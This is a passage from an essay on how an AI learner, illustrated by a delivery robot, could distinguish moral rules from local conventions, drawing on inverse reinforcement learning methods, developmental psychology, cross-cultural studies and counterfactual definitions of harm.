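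Like earlier methods of constraint inference, their program is given the rewards and improves its constraint in rounds, but it fits one constraint to all the tasks together. In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The program never interacted with the real maze, but was given expert demonstrations of ten tasks with different starts and goals. It recovered most of the walls when it used all ten tasks together. When it used only one task, it also inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining them afterwards failed too.

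Varied tasks would remove many false bans from the robot's list. A program that watched window cleaners as well as couriers would not conclude that ladders are forbidden, because window cleaners carry them. But window cleaners and couriers both keep right, shake hands and refrain from shoving, so the program would count keeping right as a constraint, just like the ban on shoving. Kim and colleagues assume that the constraints and dynamics are the same across tasks, and they prove that the learned constraint will work well on average for new tasks of the same general kind. Their guarantee covers a new errand in the same city but not one in another city, where conventions may differ.

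Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also learn the individual preferences. Their program, MOCI, takes an unlabeled mixture of routes from different types of people, estimates which type produced each route, and fits a reward to each type. It then looks for forbidden states that make everyone's routes more probable. In the test, some simulated walkers liked grass and others liked rocks, and all of them had to stay out of the water. From ten routes of each type, MOCI inferred both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that no walker had happened to visit.

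On a grid of 25 squares, MOCI recovered the constraints with an error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Separating the types probably accounts for little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI, its average error over 50 trials was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two, a small difference given how much the trials varied.

If the company gave MOCI the pooled footage from both cities, the program would apply something close to the designer's test, because it considers a state a possible constraint only if nobody in the data ever entered it. Some people walk on the right and others on the left, so neither side could be forbidden, and MOCI would model the difference as a matter of taste, like a preference between grass and rocks. It would no longer class the convention as a ban, but it would still describe it badly. People who keep left do so because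 others do, and MOCI's preferences do not depend on what other people do.

The ban on shoving would fare worse, because MOCI looks only for absolute constraints that no one breaks, and a single shove in either city would remove the ban from the candidates. With a slip rate of 1%, the log would contain many shoves. Any convention that both cities kept perfectly would stay on the list. In Shah and colleagues' example of shared constraints, aggressive and cautious drivers on a road all face the same speed limits and lane boundaries. An authority can change these rules, and the program has no basis for separating them from anything else that all the drivers respect.

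In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues take account of circumstances instead. A household robot should respect privacy when entering a bathroom someone may be using, but that norm doesn't apply in the kitchen. Their program learns a separate reward for each norm and a function that estimates how strongly each norm applies in the current situation. It then acts on the combined reward or on the norm with the highest score.

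The program learned two tasks, each from 500 demonstrations. In one, a waiter at a party should bring drinks to guests who want them and avoid the others. In the other, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should approach only when the runner takes a break. In tests, the program served the guests much as the expert did, matched the expert's success rate in helping the runner, and rarely interrupted when the runner wanted no help.

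A version for the delivery robot could include the city in the context. It would learn that keeping right applies at home but not in the second city, while the ban on shoving applies in both. This is a better record than a single list of bans and would let the robot behave correctly in both places. But a ban that two cities happen to share would get the same scores as one that holds even without a rule. In a third city, the robot would have to rely on whatever the function predicted. Adding to the context whether the council has lifted a ban would help only if the demonstrations included a day when it had. Guo and colleagues also assume that the experts comply with the norms, so a custom that every expert follows will count as a norm whether it is moral or conventional.

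### How people use the cue

Three-year-olds treat a stranger differently depending on which kind of rule the stranger breaks. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, tested 64 German children between 40 and 44 months old. Each child joined an adult and a puppet named Max in a group called the Daxos and received a matching bracelet. Another puppet, Henri, wore a different bracelet, spoke with a French accent and said he was a Fendi from another country.

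In the game tasks, the adult demonstrated an action, such as using a suction cup to push a block across a board into a gutter. The puppet then tilted the board to get the block into the gutter. In the harm tasks, the adult made something, such as a drawing of a flower on a balloon, and the puppet destroyed it. The adult had turned away, so the child had to decide whether to object. Each child saw four tasks of one kind with one of the puppets, and the child's score, from 0 to 4, was the number of tasks in which he or she protested.

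| Transgression | Average protest against Max | Average protest against Henri | Children who protested at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the game differently | 1.81 | 0.56 | 13 of 16 against Max, 6 of 16 against Henri |
| Destroying the adult's work | 1.81 | 1.75 | 11 of 16 against each puppet |

The children held Max to the rules of the game and mostly let Henri play as he liked, but they objected when either of them destroyed something. Schmidt and colleagues wondered whether the children had taken the adult's announcement, "We do it like this!", to mean that the game rules were only for Daxos, or had thought that Henri didn't understand it. In a follow-up with 32 more children, the adult used a neutral phrase and the foreign puppet had no accent. The children still protested more in the game tasks against their own group's puppet (an average of 2.06) than against the foreign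 one (0.75).

These children had known the games for only a few minutes and had never seen how the Fendi play them, so they must have assumed from the start that a game rule binds only the group's members. The experiment varied who acted but not where. The victim in the harm tasks was always from the child's own group, and Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether children would defend an outsider as readily. Still, the result suggests that it would be useful for the robot's log to include how locals respond to tourists, since this would provide evidence of how widely a rule applies without any footage from abroad.

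Adults use agreement as evidence more directly. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report several experiments in which people used consensus to infer whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to a group. People were more likely to regard a claim as universal when they learned that the vast majority agreed with it than when they learned that a bare majority did. Ayars and Nichols argue that this can be reasonable. People who think about a question have something to converge on if it has a single true answer, so their opinions should be more scattered if the truth differs from group to group.

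Nichols (2021) adds in *Rational Rules* that when people acquire a norm, they tend to presume that it holds universally, and some give this up when they find that many others disagree. He doubts that the evidence justifies the initial presumption, though he thinks it may be a useful bias. Other influences on these judgments have little to do with evidence. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) list social distance and whether people are cooperating or competing, alongside perceived consensus. On their account, calling a moral view objective or relative partly signals how much disagreement one is willing to tolerate.

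Learners can also limit a rule too narrowly. According to May's *Review of Nichols*, Nichols uses the size principle to explain parochial rules, such as a ban on stealing that protects only members of one's own community. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples, the narrower ones make those examples more probable. Suppose half of all possible victims are neighbors, and a child hears ten thefts condemned, all from neighbors. If the rule forbids stealing from anyone and the examples are a random sample of what it forbids, the probability that all ten victims are neighbors is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 if the rule protects only neighbors.

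The principle works only if examples from elsewhere could have turned up, so a designer should not apply it to the home log. Every entry comes from home because the engineers filmed only there, and they would have done so whether the ban on shoving held everywhere or just in their city.

### Communities that copied one another

The two-city calculation extends to more cities. Suppose the designer again thinks that, under the local hypothesis, any given city has only a 30% chance of lacking the rule. Then each city where nobody does the act multiplies the odds in favor of the general hypothesis by about 1.4. Ten such cities favor it by about 31 to 1, which is nearly as strong as the evidence from one city known to have no rule. But this holds only if the ten cities arrived at their rules independently. Suppose they all took their rules from one old empire, which had a 70% chance of having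 this rule. Then either all ten cities have it or none does, and together they favor the general hypothesis by only 1.43 to 1, no better than a single city watched for a long time.

Societies that got a rule from a common source do not provide independent evidence about it. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the nineteenth century. It also applies to individual opinions. If a thousand people learned a rule from the same teacher, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that Nichols's defense of reasoning from consensus depends on substantive assumptions, and they examine in particular whether people's moral beliefs are independent.

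A belief in universal rules may produce the agreement that seems to support it. In the simulations of *The meta-wisdom of crowds* (2021), populations that leaned toward universalism settled coordination problems faster and earned higher total payoffs than those that leaned toward relativism. The universalist populations also eliminated diversity and locked in inequalities. A later observer would find everyone following the same rule, although a different rule might have worked just as well.

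Conventions can also spread across the whole world because each country gains by following the others, as with the distress call "Mayday". A learner that compared distress calls in fifty ports would find the same word in all of them. If it knew that such a convention had a 99% chance of spreading everywhere, it would treat the agreement as almost no evidence that the word was morally required, because the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If it assumed instead that each port had chosen its word independently, it would become nearly certain that the word was morally required.

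### Rules that almost every society shares

The best-known cross-cultural survey of moral rules is *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). They searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for statements about seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions. In 961 of 962 observations, the society regarded the behavior as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly, because it showed dominance. In *Moral Universals* (2024), Alfano, Cheong and Curry used a word-counting program to extend the search to 196 more societies, and found most of the seven values in most of those societies.

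The sample in the 2019 survey came from many cultural regions, so copying is a less likely explanation for shared values than it would be among ten neighboring cities. The results are good evidence that some very general values are not local inventions. But each record describes what a society values at home, not whether its members think the same behavior would be good among people who didn't value it. Deference to superiors, which is also on the list, may be valued everywhere, but what it requires depends on what the superiors want.

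The seven values are also much more abstract than the rules in a robot's log, and whether a rule varies depends on how one describes it. "Shake hands" changes between the two cities, but "greet people respectfully" doesn't. Societies may all respect possession and still disagree about whether a field, a fish or a path can belong to anyone. A learner can't work out which description to use by comparing the cities. If it describes rules by bodily movements, it will find differences nearly everywhere and classify too much as convention, and if it describes them by purposes, it will find agreement nearly everywhere and classify too much as moral.

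### Grave wrongs that a community accepts

Strong evidence of variation can also mislead a learner. Suppose the company trained a robot on records from ancient Athens, where people bought slaves openly, and from a modern city, where nobody does. The designer's test would classify the ban on slavery as conventional, like keeping right, and a few days of records from an Athenian market would make the odds in favor of that answer overwhelming. Yet most of the people whom Kelly and colleagues surveyed rejected slavery in ancient Greece and Rome too. They knew that practice had varied, but they still thought the ban applied where nobody followed it.

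The error comes from assuming that both communities think alike. Footage from Athens shows what Athenians accepted. A modern ban on slavery is generalizable if modern people think slavery was wrong in Athens too, which no Athenian's behavior can reveal. When two communities behave differently, both may regard the matter as up to local custom, as with greetings, or they may disagree about what is wrong everywhere.

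A learner can't tell whether a rule is moral or conventional by counting the communities that follow it. If nine cities in a sample accept child marriage and one forbids it, a learner that goes by the majority will treat the ban as a local peculiarity, even if everyone in the tenth city thinks the other nine are doing something terrible. A designer could instruct the learner to side with the tenth city, but the learner would then have to side with any city that had an unusual ban, including a ban on eating a certain food. To treat the two bans differently, the learner needs information about the acts themselves, such as how marriage affects the child and how the food affects the person who eats it.

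## The structure of harm as evidence

Child marriage injures a child, but eating a forbidden food injures nobody, as far as an outsider can tell. The simplest way to use such facts is to call a rule moral if breaking it hurts someone. This test correctly classes the rule against shoving a stranger as moral and the rule against wearing pajamas to school as conventional, but it fails for driving. A motorist who drives on the left side of a Boston street may kill someone, yet the rule she breaks is the standard example of a convention.

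Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, explain where the rule of thumb goes wrong. Harm is practice-dependent if an act does it only because of what others in the community do or expect, and practice-independent if the act would do it whatever they did. Driving on the left does harm only where other people drive on the right. The danger is real, but it depends on an arrangement that people could change by agreement. Torturing a puppy causes pain under any arrangement, and selling counterfeit concert tickets likewise cheats the buyers. Royzman and his co-authors trace the distinction to Turiel and think that readers of his work often overlook it.

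### Computing the harm twice

A learner can separate the two kinds of harm by computing what an act does under the present practice and then under an alternative one. Let H(a, P) be the harm that act a does to other people when everyone else follows practice P. The useful quantity is how much worse it is to break the rule than to keep it:

D(P) = H(breaking the rule, P) − H(keeping the rule, P).

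The table uses the same illustrative losses as before: 1,000 for a car crash, 1 for an awkward greeting and 50 for a shove. In the alternative practice, everyone else drives on the left, bows and shoves.

| Act | Harm where others follow the home practice | Harm where others follow the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on the left | 1,000 | 0 |
| Drive on the right | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bow | 1 | 0 |
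| Shake hands | 0 | 1 |
| Shove | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

For driving, D is 1,000 at home and −1,000 under the alternative. For greeting, it goes from 1 to −1. In both cases, breaking the home rule becomes the considerate thing to do once everyone else has changed, which is roughly what the fifth clause of Lewis's definition requires of a convention. For shoving, D is 50 in both columns. The size of the harm doesn't matter here, since D changes sign for both driving and greeting even though a crash is a thousand times worse than a clumsy greeting.

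Many harms depend only partly on common practice. A shove might hurt less in a city where everyone shoves, because people brace themselves and nobody takes it as an insult. If the insult accounts for 15 of the 50 units of harm, D falls from 50 to 35. The robot should then treat 35 units as practice-independent and 15 as practice-dependent.

Unlimited footage from home left the robot's probability that the ban on shoving is moral at 0.5, but this calculation can change it. Suppose interviews about other rules had shown that 80% of moral prohibitions, but only 5% of conventions, forbid acts that would still do harm if the practice changed. Finding that shoving is such an act would favor the moral hypothesis by 16 to 1 and raise its probability to 0.94. A designer shouldn't assume a much higher ratio, because many people in the surveys on whipping and military training excused a harm that no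 change of practice would remove.

The result also depends on what the learner changes when it models an alternative practice. Nobody thinks rugby players wrong each other by knocking one another down, because they have all agreed to play. If the alternative practice could include everyone's consent, most harmful acts would no longer be wrong. The designer should therefore keep people's bodies and wishes the same and change only what they do, what they expect and what they take an act to mean.

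The learner needs to calculate the effect of consent separately. A courier who cuts across a private garden disturbs an owner who wants to be left alone, whatever the neighbors do about other gardens, so D is positive under every practice. But D drops to zero if the owner invites the courier in. The practice-change test gives the learner evidence that the rule is generalizable, but doesn't show that the owner can waive it.

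A practice-dependent harm can also remain after an authority permits the act. If a council repealed its traffic law and drivers kept driving on the right, driving on the left would be as deadly as before. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967, it arranged for everyone to switch at the same moment. An interviewer who asks whether driving on the left would be all right if the council allowed it should therefore specify what the other drivers do. Otherwise, a listener who assumes they still drive on the right will say no, and the interviewer may wrongly record that answer as a moral judgment.

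The test misses some wrongs. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated world, one agent who skips her turn at cleaning the river hardly changes the water, whether the others keep cleaning or have all stopped, so D is close to zero in both cases. People may still think she wrongs the others by leaving the work to them, and a learner would need some notion of fairness to represent that judgment.

### Offence that depends on a convention

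The only harm in a botched greeting is the offence someone takes, since nothing happens to his body. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* argues that such offences can be genuine rather than mistakes by the person who takes them. It gives the example of a society with a convention against touching strangers with the left hand. Someone who deliberately does so there shows disrespect, whether the convention began in hygiene, religion or superstition, because violating a convention about respect is a way of being disrespectful.

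A robot that ignored harm that depends on a local practice would treat people badly. It should count the offence in full when deciding how to act, and exclude it only when estimating whether the rule would hold elsewhere. Part of the left-hand rule may also not be conventional, because a visitor who knowingly breaks the custom to humiliate someone would find another way to humiliate people in a country without it.

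### A stable principle and its local form

Driving rules have the same two layers. The general rule, "Do not endanger other people on the road," takes the form "Keep right" in Boston and "Keep left" in Singapore. Breaking the general rule does harm in both places, so D stays positive when the practice changes, even though the forbidden movement is different.

This gives the designer a way to choose between descriptions of a rule, which comparing cities did not. She can start with the bodily movement and make the description more general until breaking the rule is harmful whatever the local practice is. For driving she stops at "do not endanger others", and for greetings at something like "do not snub people". The ban on shoving does not need to be made more general, because a shove hurts its victim under either practice. She still has to know why each act is harmful in order to write the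 more general description.

The general principle can't replace the local rule. Ferreira (2017), in *Limited Conventions about Morals*, describes situations where people share a principle that rules out some actions but permits several others, and the best choice depends on what everyone else does. A driver who only wants to avoid endangering anyone can't tell from that aim which side of the road to drive on. Ferreira argues that communities solve such problems with "limited conventions", which are conventions in Lewis's sense except that people measure an outcome's benefit by how well it satisfies their principles. He claims that people in these situations can reliably follow the principle only by following the convention.

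Queuing is his everyday example. In most shops, customers join a line, and one who walks straight to the counter frustrates everyone else. In many bars, people go directly to the counter, and a customer who tries to queue may never get a drink. Going straight to the counter takes other people's turns in the shop but not in the bar. A robot sent to collect an order needs to know which arrangement applies, as well as the principle that it should not take someone else's turn.

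Ferreira also argues that conventions let people take part in their community's moral life without fully understanding the principles behind it. The robot does this at home, where its keeping right protects pedestrians even if it has learned nothing about collisions. Its lack of understanding becomes a problem only when it moves somewhere else.

The principle also limits what an authority can change. In *Constraints on Conventions*, Dahl and Waltzer (2019) start from the common view that authorities or a consensus can alter conventions about eating, dress, speech and play. The way children and adults actually judge conventional norms raises two puzzles for this view, which Dahl and Waltzer propose to resolve by looking at the constraints on conventions.

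The road example shows how such a constraint could produce puzzling answers. Suppose the council let drivers use either side, and each chose at random. Two drivers who met would be on a collision course half the time. If they crashed every time that happened, the average loss would be 500, compared with 0 when everyone keeps to the same side. The council can therefore sensibly change the rule from "keep right" to "keep left", but not abolish it.

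Someone who understands the convention of driving on the right may give two answers that seem to conflict. She may say that driving on the left would be all right if the rule were "keep left", but not if there were no rule about sides. A researcher who asked only about the second case would classify keeping right as independent of authority. Researchers who want to identify conventions should therefore ask people to imagine a different rule, not just the absence of the current one.

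### How children use an act's effects

Turiel thought that children work out that hitting is wrong by seeing its effects. He imagined a nursery-school child who wants a swing, pushes off the child who is using it and hits him. In Turiel's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a child who is watching connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, and considers whether the attacker had a valid reason. She then imagines that the push never happened, compares the two outcomes and prefers the one in which nobody gets hurt. From this she concludes, without having to be told a rule, that people ought not to hit each other.

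The encyclopedia entry points out several gaps in Turiel's account. He doesn't explain how the child knows which motives are valid, or why she prefers the outcome in which the other child is unharmed. "It would be better if he were unharmed" also doesn't logically imply "people ought not to hit", so the child either has a further premise or makes a kind of inference that Turiel doesn't describe. Finally, he doesn't explain how she gets from judging that the push was wrong to her answers about permission and other schools.

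The child compares a push with no push while everything else stays the same. Where everyone else drives on the right, the same comparison would show her that driving on the left is terrible, because it compares a crash with no crash. To learn that the driving rule depends on people's arrangements and the rule against pushing doesn't, she also has to imagine those arrangements changing, and the practice-change test suggests that this might be enough.

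Familiar acts make it hard to test whether children reason from effects, since a four-year-old has heard many times that hitting is wrong. In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Transgressions* (1985), Judith Smetana avoided this problem by using made-up words for some of the acts. She described some of these acts by their effects, such as making another child cry, and others by a ban that held only in a particular setting. The children had no earlier lessons about these acts, but they still tended to treat the harmful ones as moral and the banned ones as conventional. This is strong evidence that children can reason from effects, but it doesn't show that they can detect harm for themselves, because the harm was included in the descriptions.

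In *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) told stories about familiar acts to 72 children aged three, four and five and to 24 undergraduates. In some stories the acts had their normal effects, and in others the effects were reversed, so that hitting, for example, caused pleasure. Participants used a character's intention to predict what the character would do. In the reversed world, someone who wanted to be kind might hit. Participants also had to combine intention, act and outcome in moral judgments. When deciding on punishment, many three-year-olds considered only the intention or only the outcome, while older participants more often required both to be bad. Zelazo and colleagues conclude that children have an early understanding of harm.

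Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) returned to these stories, along with others from a 2001 study by Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson. Their 169 participants were children aged four to eight and adults. In some stories a well-meaning character accidentally caused harm, and in others a character tried to do harm but the outcome was good. Neuroscience News' *Study Challenges Widely Held View About Children's Moral Judgement* (2016) reports that when the team asked the original question, whether the act was acceptable, it closely replicated the original finding that answers mostly followed the outcome. When the team reworded the question, answers depended much more on intentions.

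A designer needs to separate the question of whether a rule is moral or conventional from the question of how much to blame someone for breaking it. If a courier trips and knocks someone over, the victim is hurt as much as if he had shoved them, but few people would blame him in the same way. A robot that learned about harm only from scoldings would confuse the rule's status with the person's blame. It should use what happens to the victim to estimate the rule's status, and use the courier's intention only to judge the courier.

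Children may also be tracking an act's seriousness, which usually goes together with harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a 2002 conference paper in which Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional transgressions for perceived seriousness. The children no longer told the two kinds apart, and tended to regard the conventional rules as more obligatory. If that result holds up, hitting and pajamas are a poor pair for testing the cue, because they differ in seriousness as well as in the kind of harm. Driving on the wrong side of the road and petty theft would be a better pair, because the conventional offence is much more dangerous.

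### Spitting in a glass of water

If people used only harm to separate the two kinds of rule, they should give the same answers about a harmless but disgusting act as about wearing pajamas. Shaun Nichols predicted in 2002 that they wouldn't. In his theory, children learn all bans from the people around them, but bans that come with strong feelings, such as sympathy for a victim or disgust, get special treatment. In one of his stories, a dinner guest named Bill spits in his water glass before drinking from it. Nichols asked whether this would be all right if the hosts had said beforehand that guests could do it.

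Participants answered questions about the disgusting acts more as they did those about hitting than those about pajamas, although they explained these answers by citing disgust. In a second experiment, Nichols measured how easily participants felt disgust. Those who felt it easily rated the acts as more serious and were less likely to think that the host's permission made them acceptable.

Nichols hadn't asked whether Bill's spitting affected anyone else. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked this, 71% of participants said it had a negative effect on the other guests. Those participants were more likely to say the spitting was wrong even with the host's permission. In another experiment, the team measured sensitivity to disgust two weeks before telling the stories, so that the stories could not influence the scores. Disgust sensitivity no longer correlated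 with whether people thought the act would be wrong in a country that accepted it or where no norm forbade it, but their ratings of harm did. Royzman (2011) notes that in the 2009 work, perceived harm, not negative feeling, best predicted whether people moralized the spitting or sibling incest.

The guests' disgust could also explain why participants in Nichols's study treated the ban as independent of authority but didn't extend it to other places. The host's permission doesn't stop the guests from feeling sick, so the harm remains. In a country where nobody minds spitting, no guests are upset and that harm doesn't occur. A learner should therefore compute the effect of a permission separately from the effect of a different practice, just as it should store the two properties of a rule separately.

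It is less clear that perceiving harm causes people to condemn an act, because they might condemn it first and then look for a victim. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, 2019) recounts the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants condemned them. When pressed for reasons, they tended at first to cite harms such as psychological distress, although the story ruled these out. They may have reasonably disbelieved the story, or they may have invented a harm to justify a reaction they already had. A correlation between reported harm and condemnation is consistent with both explanations, so a designer can't assume that every harm people mention is the reason for their rule.

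Royzman, Leeman and Baron thought their results supported Turiel's view that people moralize acts that hurt others, but not his account of how children learn to do so. They suggested that people may be born with a basic ban on harming others, which gives some of the rules they learn a special standing. They compared this ban to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. The robot can't get such a ban from its log, so its engineers would have to program it in.

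### Harm that an outsider cannot see

In 1987, Richard Shweder and his colleagues published a comparison of orthodox Hindus who lived around an old temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighborhood in Chicago. Both groups considered it a moral offence for a man to kick a sleeping dog. They disagreed about a son who gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered both serious moral transgressions, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with either. The Indians also treated very few rules as conventional. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that Turiel's link between morality and harm did not hold in India.

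Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians did see harm. By their account, the community believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. It also believed that fish was a "hot" food that might arouse the widow and lead her to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. So the two groups could agree that hurting people is wrong and still disagree about whether eating chicken hurts anyone.

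The practice-change test therefore gives different results when it starts from different beliefs. If a son's meal endangered his father's soul, it would do so even if every other son in the city ate chicken. D would be positive under both practices, and the result would match the Indian participants' answer. An engineer from Chicago who filled in the values herself would enter 0 and conclude that the rule was at most a local custom.

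A robot meant to learn how a community views its own rules should use the community's beliefs about harm, even if the robot's designers don't want it to act on all of them. If the designers first replace those beliefs with their own, the robot will learn only how the community would view its rules if it agreed with the designers.

Jonathan Haidt tried to solve the problem of unseen harms by asking people about them. In 1993 he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published a study using stories about private acts that were shocking but meant to be harmless. In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place, and in a third, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, and if so, who and how.

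The participants came from Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities: Porto Alegre, which was fairly wealthy and westernized, and Recife, which was much poorer. People in Recife were the most likely to treat the acts as moral transgressions, and people in Philadelphia were the least likely. But social class mattered much more than city. In all three places, people of lower socioeconomic status were more likely to treat the acts as moral transgressions.

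Haidt's criteria for a moral judgment differed from Turiel's. He asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, which Turiel's followers don't count as a criterion. He also asked whether it would be acceptable if people in one country did the act often and people in another never did it. He didn't ask whether an authority could permit it. So his study is some evidence that people generalize bans on acts they consider harmless across countries, but it doesn't show whether they think an authority could lift those bans.

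In 2016 and 2020, two studies by Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues combined Haidt's question about harm with criterion questions close to Turiel's. Their stories included eating a dead pet, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they described as harmless. This is the best evidence against a rule that counts only harm, because the participants judged the harm themselves and the interviewers asked about both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers the question open and calls for more research of this quality.

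The rule against cleaning a toilet with the flag might also have two layers. A piece of cloth stands for a nation only because people treat it that way, and in a country with a different flag it could be a rag. An official who permits people to clean toilets with the flag doesn't change what it stands for, so a participant may still see the act as an insult to the nation. If so, she holds a stable rule against insulting the nation, and its local form depends on a convention about cloth. This would explain her answers even though no one is injured. But a designer would then have to add loyalty and sacredness to the list of things an act can damage, and each addition makes it easier to fit almost any rule to the list after the fact.

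*Representations of moral violations* reconciles some of these findings by separating the features people expect moral violations to have from the acts they count as violations. It presents evidence that people largely agree about the features but differ in predictable ways about the acts. If that is right, a learner could use much the same features in Chicago and Bhubaneswar but would need local information to decide which acts have them.

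### People who cannot imagine the practice away

Some disagreements may arise because some people carry out the test better than others. A person has to set aside the embarrassment and disruption that pajamas would cause in her own office to see that they would be harmless in an office where everyone wears them. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin expected people who reflect more to do this more reliably. They measured reflection with three math puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer.

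The researchers recruited Americans over the internet and analyzed the answers of 698, of whom 572 took part in the first of two studies. They predicted that people who scored low on reflection would more often condemn wearing pajamas at work, even in a culture that approved of it. They expected no such difference for selling counterfeit tickets, which hurts the buyers whatever the culture approves of. The results clearly supported the general pattern, in which more reflective people reserved moral condemnation for acts that are harmful in themselves and less reflective people extended it to other violations. Political views, age, gender, education and trust in gut feelings did not fully account for the difference.

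Consensual sibling incest was the difficult case. Royzman and colleagues expected people to judge it as they judged wearing pajamas, and cited a 1991 study in which Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb questioned high school and college students. 53% thought incest should be legal in the United States, and 68% thought it should be legal in another country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead emphasizes that a substantial number of participants in the same study called incest wrong whatever the law or the country, usually citing custom or what is natural rather than harm. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because someone can think an act is wrong and still think it should be legal. Turiel and his co-authors chose not to call such judgments moral, which preserves the link between morality and harm only by narrowing the meaning of "moral."

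Royzman and his colleagues also suggested that the class differences in Haidt's study might come from differences in reasoning, because other research had linked poverty to worse performance on cognitive tasks. They didn't test this by comparing richer and poorer people, and the encyclopedia entry recommends skepticism. Poorer participants may have had good reasons to expect harm, since a scandal can do more damage where neighbors depend on one another for work and loans.

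A machine could easily make the mistake that Royzman and his co-authors attribute to hasty reasoners. If it learned the effects of pajamas from footage of ordinary offices, it would predict stares and lost business wherever someone wore them, enter a harm in both columns of the table, and classify the dress code as moral. The accuracy of the calculation depends on the machine's model of how people would react under a practice it hasn't seen.

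### Counterfactual harm

The practice-change test assumes that the robot can compute H, the harm of an act. That takes more than adding up the bad things that follow, since some of them would have happened anyway. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action instead. Suppose the agent took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. Let ā be the default action and U the value of an outcome for the person affected. The harm is

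h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have had. The first factor is the probability of each of these outcomes, given everything that actually happened. The second is how much better off the person would have been. It is never negative, so a benefit in one case doesn't cancel a harm in another.

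Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first drug harms nobody. The second kills 20%, and half of those would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients. A machine that only maximized survival would rate the two drugs equally, while one that subtracted a penalty for harm would choose the first.

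Suppose the robot at the doorway waits by default. If it pushes a woman and bruises her, her welfare falls to −50, whereas waiting would have left it at 0, so the harm is 50. Now suppose a flowerpot was about to fall on her, and waiting would have left her welfare at −1,000. The push causes the same bruise, but the harm is now max{0, −1,000 − (−50)} = 0. A learner that only counted bruises would miss this difference.

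The same formula applies on the pavement. As before, let 90% of oncoming walkers keep right at home and 10% in the second city, and let each collision do 5 units of harm. If the robot goes left at home, it hits the 90% who keep right. It would have missed all of them by keeping right, so the expected harm of going left is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

| The robot's act, compared with the default | Expected harm at home | Expected harm in the second city |
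|---|---|---|
| Going left, default right | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Going right, default left | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing, default waiting | 50 | 50 |

Each entry involves two imagined changes. The formula changes the robot's action and keeps the city as it was. Moving from one column to the next changes what everyone else does. The definition doesn't specify this change, so it has to come from the designer's model of the city.

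The designer also has to choose the default. At the doorway, it should be to leave the other person alone, whatever the local custom. If the default were whatever people normally do, then in a city where everyone shoves, the robot's shove would leave its victim no worse off than the default. The harm would be 50 at home and 0 in the shoving city, so the learner would wrongly conclude that the ban is conventional. Greetings have no obvious default, since ignoring an acquaintance may itself be rude.

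The robot can't get the probabilities in the formula from footage alone, because each depends on an event that didn't happen. It needs a causal model of what its actions do to people. Engineers can build much of this model for collisions and falls, and they can use a traffic simulator to put every car on the other side of the road. Insults are harder to model. The robot's log of the five shoves might show five people stumbling and protesting, but not how much of the protest was about pain and how much was about a broken expectation. To predict how much people would protest over a broken expectation in a city where shoving is normal, the robot would need to know what people there take a shove to mean.

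### Customs that injure the people who follow them

The calculations so far have concerned the harm of breaking a rule, but some conventions do more harm when people follow them than when they break them. For about a thousand years, families in China bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke and many of the women could hardly walk. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that the practice was a convention that families followed to make their daughters marriageable. A family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter without a husband.

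Suppose foot-binding does a girl 50 units of harm and failing to marry does her 100, in a society where few women can support themselves. If other families stopped binding and wouldn't let their sons marry women with bound feet, a girl with bound feet would suffer both harms.

| Choice for one daughter | Her loss where other families bind | Her loss where other families don't |
|---|---|---|
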